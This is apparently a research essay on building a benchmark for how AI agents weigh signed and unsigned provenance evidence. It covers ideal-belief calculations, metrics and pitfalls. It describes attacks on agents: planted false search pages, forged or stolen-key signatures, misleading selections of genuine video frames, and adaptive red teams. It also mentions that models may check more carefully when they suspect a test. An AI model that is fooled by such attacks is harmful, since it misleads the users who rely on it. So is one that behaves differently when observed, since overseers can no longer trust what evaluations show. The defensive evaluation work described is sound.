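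The test needs broken and revoked signatures as well as missing ones, because a model might respond to the presence of a signature whether or not it is valid. Pradhan and Goley found something similar in two open models, whose internal activity reflected whether a source had given statistics, but not whether the statistics were possible.

Models may defer to anything that looks official. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that false claims were especially influential when they appeared as the official output of a lookup tool, and a validator's result would reach the agent in much the same way. The tester should therefore add a control with an equally official result that has no bearing on origin, such as "file format check: passed". If that raises the agent's belief as much as a valid signature does, the agent isn't responding to the signature.

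### Calculating the ideal belief

A tester who generates the world also sets its rates, and can use them to calculate what a perfect reasoner would believe. Suppose half of the items under each authority's name are forgeries, and a claim that the named authority never made is true 10% of the time. The authorities' reliability can come from a record that the agent is able to look up. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, start from the assumption that every level of reliability is equally likely. After c correct reports and w wrong ones, the expected reliability is then:

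r = (c + 1) / (c + w + 2)

An authority that was right in all of its last 18 reports has an r of 19/20, or 0.95. One that was right in 9 of 18 has an r of 0.5. With illustrative rates for each signature state, the ideal beliefs are:

| Signature | Share of genuine items | Share of forgeries | Ideal belief in the claim, reliable name | Ideal belief, unreliable name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid and trusted** | 30% | 0.5% | 0.94 | 0.49 |
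| **Valid, unknown signer** | 4% | 16% | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| **Broken** | 10% | 10% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| **Revoked** | 1% | 3.5% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| **Absent** | 55% | 70% | 0.47 | 0.28 |

In the top row, the item is genuine with probability 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.005), or about 0.98. For the reliable authority, the formula from the theory then gives 0.1 + 0.98 × (0.95 − 0.1), or about 0.94. In this world, platforms damage signatures on genuine items and forgeries equally often, so a broken signature is no evidence either way.

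The table gives no separate ideal belief for forgeries, because the agent can't see directly which items are forged. If a forger steals the reliable authority's key and signs a falsehood, the ideal belief is still 0.94. A score for accuracy alone can't show that an agent with that belief reasoned well but was unlucky. The tester must also ensure that the ideal belief depends only on information the agent has. Huang and colleagues checked this with a program that recalculated every ideal belief from the prompt's text.

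Forgeries with trusted signatures make up only 25 in every 10,000 items in this world, so a random sample would contain very few. The tester should run all 30 versions equally often, then weight the results by how common each version is to get an overall score. Each version should also run in a fresh session, because an agent that saw many signed forgeries in a row could reasonably conclude that signatures were worthless.

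When the agent can search, there are two ideals to calculate, one using only the pages the agent opened and the other using everything it could have found. An agent that matches only the first reasons well but stops searching too soon. Stopping too soon was GPT-5.4's main problem in the *DRNOISE* experiments.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Share of correct verdicts, reported for each version separately |
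| **Brier score** | Average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one |
| **Calibration error** | Average gap between stated confidence and how often the agent is right, among answers with similar confidence |
| **False rejection** | Share of genuine items that the agent disbelieves or discards |
| **Attack success rate** | Share of planted falsehoods that the agent accepts |
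| **Extra searching** | Average searches when sources conflict, minus average searches on the same question when they agree |
| **Response to the signature** | Change in belief when only the signature changes, divided by the ideal change |

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose the agent sees a signed claim that is false. If it is 95% confident in the claim, its score is 0.95², or 0.9025. If it is 60% confident, its score is 0.60², or 0.36. If the claim were true, the scores would be 0.0025 and 0.16. Being 95% confident therefore gives a better average score than being 60% confident only if more than 77.5% of such claims are true.

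More generally, if the ideal belief is b* and the agent states q, its expected score is:

(q − b*)² + b*(1 − b*)

The second part is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect reasoner. For a signed claim under the reliable name, the average penalty is 0.06 for stating 95% and 0.17 for stating 60%. Under the unreliable name, it is 0.46 for stating 95% and 0.26 for stating 60%.

The formula also helps on the real web, where nobody knows b*. Its second part is the same for every policy, so it cancels when the tester subtracts one policy's Brier score from another's on the same items. The difference estimates how much closer one policy brings the agent to the ideal belief. To calculate it, the tester needs to know only which claims turned out to be true.

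Comparing an agent's beliefs with the ideal ones is more informative than checking whether it obeys its policy. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models three reports from each of two sources and told them to count each source only once. In one condition the reports erred independently, so following the instruction meant discarding useful evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost exactly in all 744 cases, and their average squared distance from the ideal belief rose by 0.044. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 cases, and its distance fell by 0.014. When the reports from each source were exact copies, the same instruction improved Claude Haiku 5.5's beliefs.

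No single measure in the table is enough. An agent that always answered 50% would be perfectly calibrated in a test where half the claims are true, but useless. In the Synthetic Web, Shah and Ozgur asked agents how confident they were in their own answers. o4-mini got nearly every question wrong but had the best Brier score of the six models (0.124), because it usually said it wasn't confident. A tester can avoid this problem by asking for the probability that a specified claim is true.

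As the OpenClaw test showed, an attack success rate means little without the rate of false rejection. *SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models could spot AI-generated images of official-looking notices, certificates and news pages. Llama 3.2 11B caught 86% of the fakes, but it also flagged 80% of the real images. When at most 5% of real images could be flagged, the models caught an average of 10.5% of the fakes, although Claude Opus 4.6 caught 69.5%. A test of trust policies could likewise report attack success at a fixed rate of false rejection.

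The last measure most directly tests how an agent weighs signatures. In the example world, adding a trusted signature to an unsigned notice should raise belief by 0.46 under the reliable name and by 0.22 under the unreliable one. An agent whose belief rises equally in both cases treats the signature as evidence of truth. Huang and colleagues used a similar measure for copied and new reports, where 1 is ideal and 0 means the model ignores the difference. Two small models scored 0.03 and 0.07 after ordinary training on the task, and 0.78 and 0.77 after training that also compared matched sets of reports.

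*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that a model that already reports 100% belief in a claim can't go any higher, and that models tend to answer in round numbers. The tester should therefore ask for the agent's belief before showing it the notice, and use claims on which that belief is well away from 0% and 100%.

### What existing benchmarks supply and lack

As of early December 2026, no benchmark appears to combine media files, Content Credentials and browsing. Wang and colleagues' image collection comes closest but has no credentials. *ToolSmith* (2026), a paper on agents that search with images, lists a "provenance-aware" benchmark among its tests, but the benchmark's description is about noisy or conflicting search results, not signed files.

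A combined benchmark would have to include deceptions in which every file is genuine. *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) tested this kind of deception by taking unaltered frames from real videos, captioning them accurately, and posting a selection through several accounts to suggest something false. For example, showing waiting residents and a departing rescue boat, but not the evacuation, can suggest that rescuers abandoned people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted the false claim in 64% of trials and GPT-6 Sol in 62%. When the models were given frames sampled in order from the whole video, the rates were 1% and 8%. The study didn't test signatures, but the selection would have been just as misleading if every frame had carried a valid one.

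The parts for a combined test mostly exist already:

| Source | What it supplies | What it lacks for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Shah and Ozgur** | A generated web with known truth and a log of every search | Pictures and signatures |
| **Chen and colleagues** | Software that plants pages among real search results | Signatures and known rates of forgery |
| **Schuster and colleagues** | The same conflict with and without named sources | Browsing, and a true answer |
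| **Liao and colleagues** | The same statement with only the source's authority changed | Provenance that software can check |
| **Louck and colleagues** | A signed false claim and a tool for acting on it | Searching and media files |
| **Jiao and colleagues** | Matched claims with shared or independent origins | Searching and signatures |
| **Wang and colleagues** | Pictures, web search, and separate scores for supported and refuted items | Credentials |
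| **Yang and colleagues** | Forged official documents with real ones for comparison | Searching and credentials |

The tester can also collect real files for several of the signature states. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) examined 19 video generators. The credentials on a clip from FLUX.3 passed the researchers' checks. A clip from Runway Gen-4.5 failed validation even though its certificate led to an authority on C2PA's list, and Kling 3.0 Pro signed with a certificate it had made itself. Files like these make a better test than a line of text reading "signature invalid" because the agent's own validator has to process them.

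### What could make the results misleading

**AI judges.** Researchers often use a language model to score agents' answers. In SearchGEO, GPT-5.4 mini wrote the false pages, judged the answers, and was one of the models under test. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 check a sample of the judgements, and it agreed with all of them. But in a separate check on product recommendations, models rated the credibility of their own successfully manipulated answers 0.31 higher than GPT-5.4 mini did, on a scale from 0 to 1. A test can largely avoid this problem by asking for a verdict and a probability in a fixed format that ordinary software can score.

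Invented institutions can look fake to the agent being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to treat 13 of Jiao and colleagues' 96 well-supported claims as established, citing the pages' placeholder web addresses, which ended in ".example". With a more neutral prompt, it accepted 94 of the 96. A model that guesses it is being tested could also check more carefully than it would for a real user. The tester should give the invented sites ordinary-looking addresses on a closed network, read the agents' reasoning for signs of suspicion, and repeat part of the test with real institutions and recent events.

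Artificial worlds can also be too tidy. Shah and Ozgur left out sites of middling credibility because models had trouble telling them apart from good and bad ones. This made their results cleaner, but a real agent will meet many such sites.

Tests should include attackers who adapt to the policy, because a fixed set of forgeries measures resistance only to those forgeries. After the first round, the tester should show the policy to a separate team and give them a set budget to defeat it. The team could spend it on a stolen key, a lookalike certificate or a planted story in a reliable newspaper. The tester should report the attack success rate for both rounds.

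An agent that says it distrusts a notice may still act on it. Louck and colleagues distinguish four stages: the model names a choice, it calls a tool, the system permits the call, and the action takes effect. Their measurements stop at the tool call. A test of trust policies should give the agent a simulated task, such as sending an alert to clients, and record whether the alert goes out. Some of these tasks should be long, because *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' belief updates moved further from Bayes' rule over extended interactions.

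An agent may rely too heavily on its validator, so the tester should make the validator return wrong results in some runs and check whether the agent notices other evidence against them. Jiao and colleagues gave four models a short briefing and a label stating whether a claim had independent sources, but not the pages themselves. When the label wrongly indicated independent sources, the models presented the claim as established in 159 of 164 cases.

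**Signing rates change.** The researchers who examined video generators rechecked six of them eight days later and found that Kling 3.0 Pro had started attaching its self-signed credentials. Larger changes are likely because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic content in a machine-detectable form, as *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) notes.

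Reporting error rates separately for each signature state keeps the results useful as signing becomes more common. Suppose an agent falsely rejects 2% of genuine signed items and 40% of genuine unsigned ones. Its overall false rejection rate is 38% if 5% of genuine items are signed, and 6% if 90% are. Anyone can redo this calculation when the share of signed items changes. But the calculation assumes that the agent treats unsigned items as it did before, and a good agent should become more suspicious of them as signing spreads. The tester would have to rerun the test with the new share of signed items to find out whether it does.

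### Requirements for a first benchmark

A first test could use 100 claims. With 30 versions of each, that makes 3,000 sessions per policy, or 15,000 for the four policies and an agent with no policy. The 30 versions of a claim are not independent, so the tester should treat the claim as the unit when calculating margins of error. With 100 claims, a rate near 50% in any one version has a margin of about 10 percentage points. Halving that margin would take about 400 claims.

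The benchmark should also include three simple programs for comparison. One believes every familiar name, another rejects everything unsigned, and the third calculates the ideal belief. If the scores don't clearly separate these three, they can't show much about a language model.

The software that generates the worlds can be public, but each round needs new worlds that no developer has seen. The files should carry real manifests, and the validator should report why a check failed. The tester also has to record the exact versions of the validator, trust list and watermark detector, along with the type of computer. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* found that some detectors gave different results on different processors.

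Most of the work in testing a trust policy would be building a web whose pages, signatures and track records are all consistent with the underlying rates. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Shao and colleagues tested four commercial models on 2,976 generated worlds, with four prompts for each, for $99.45, though sessions with searching and images would cost considerably more.
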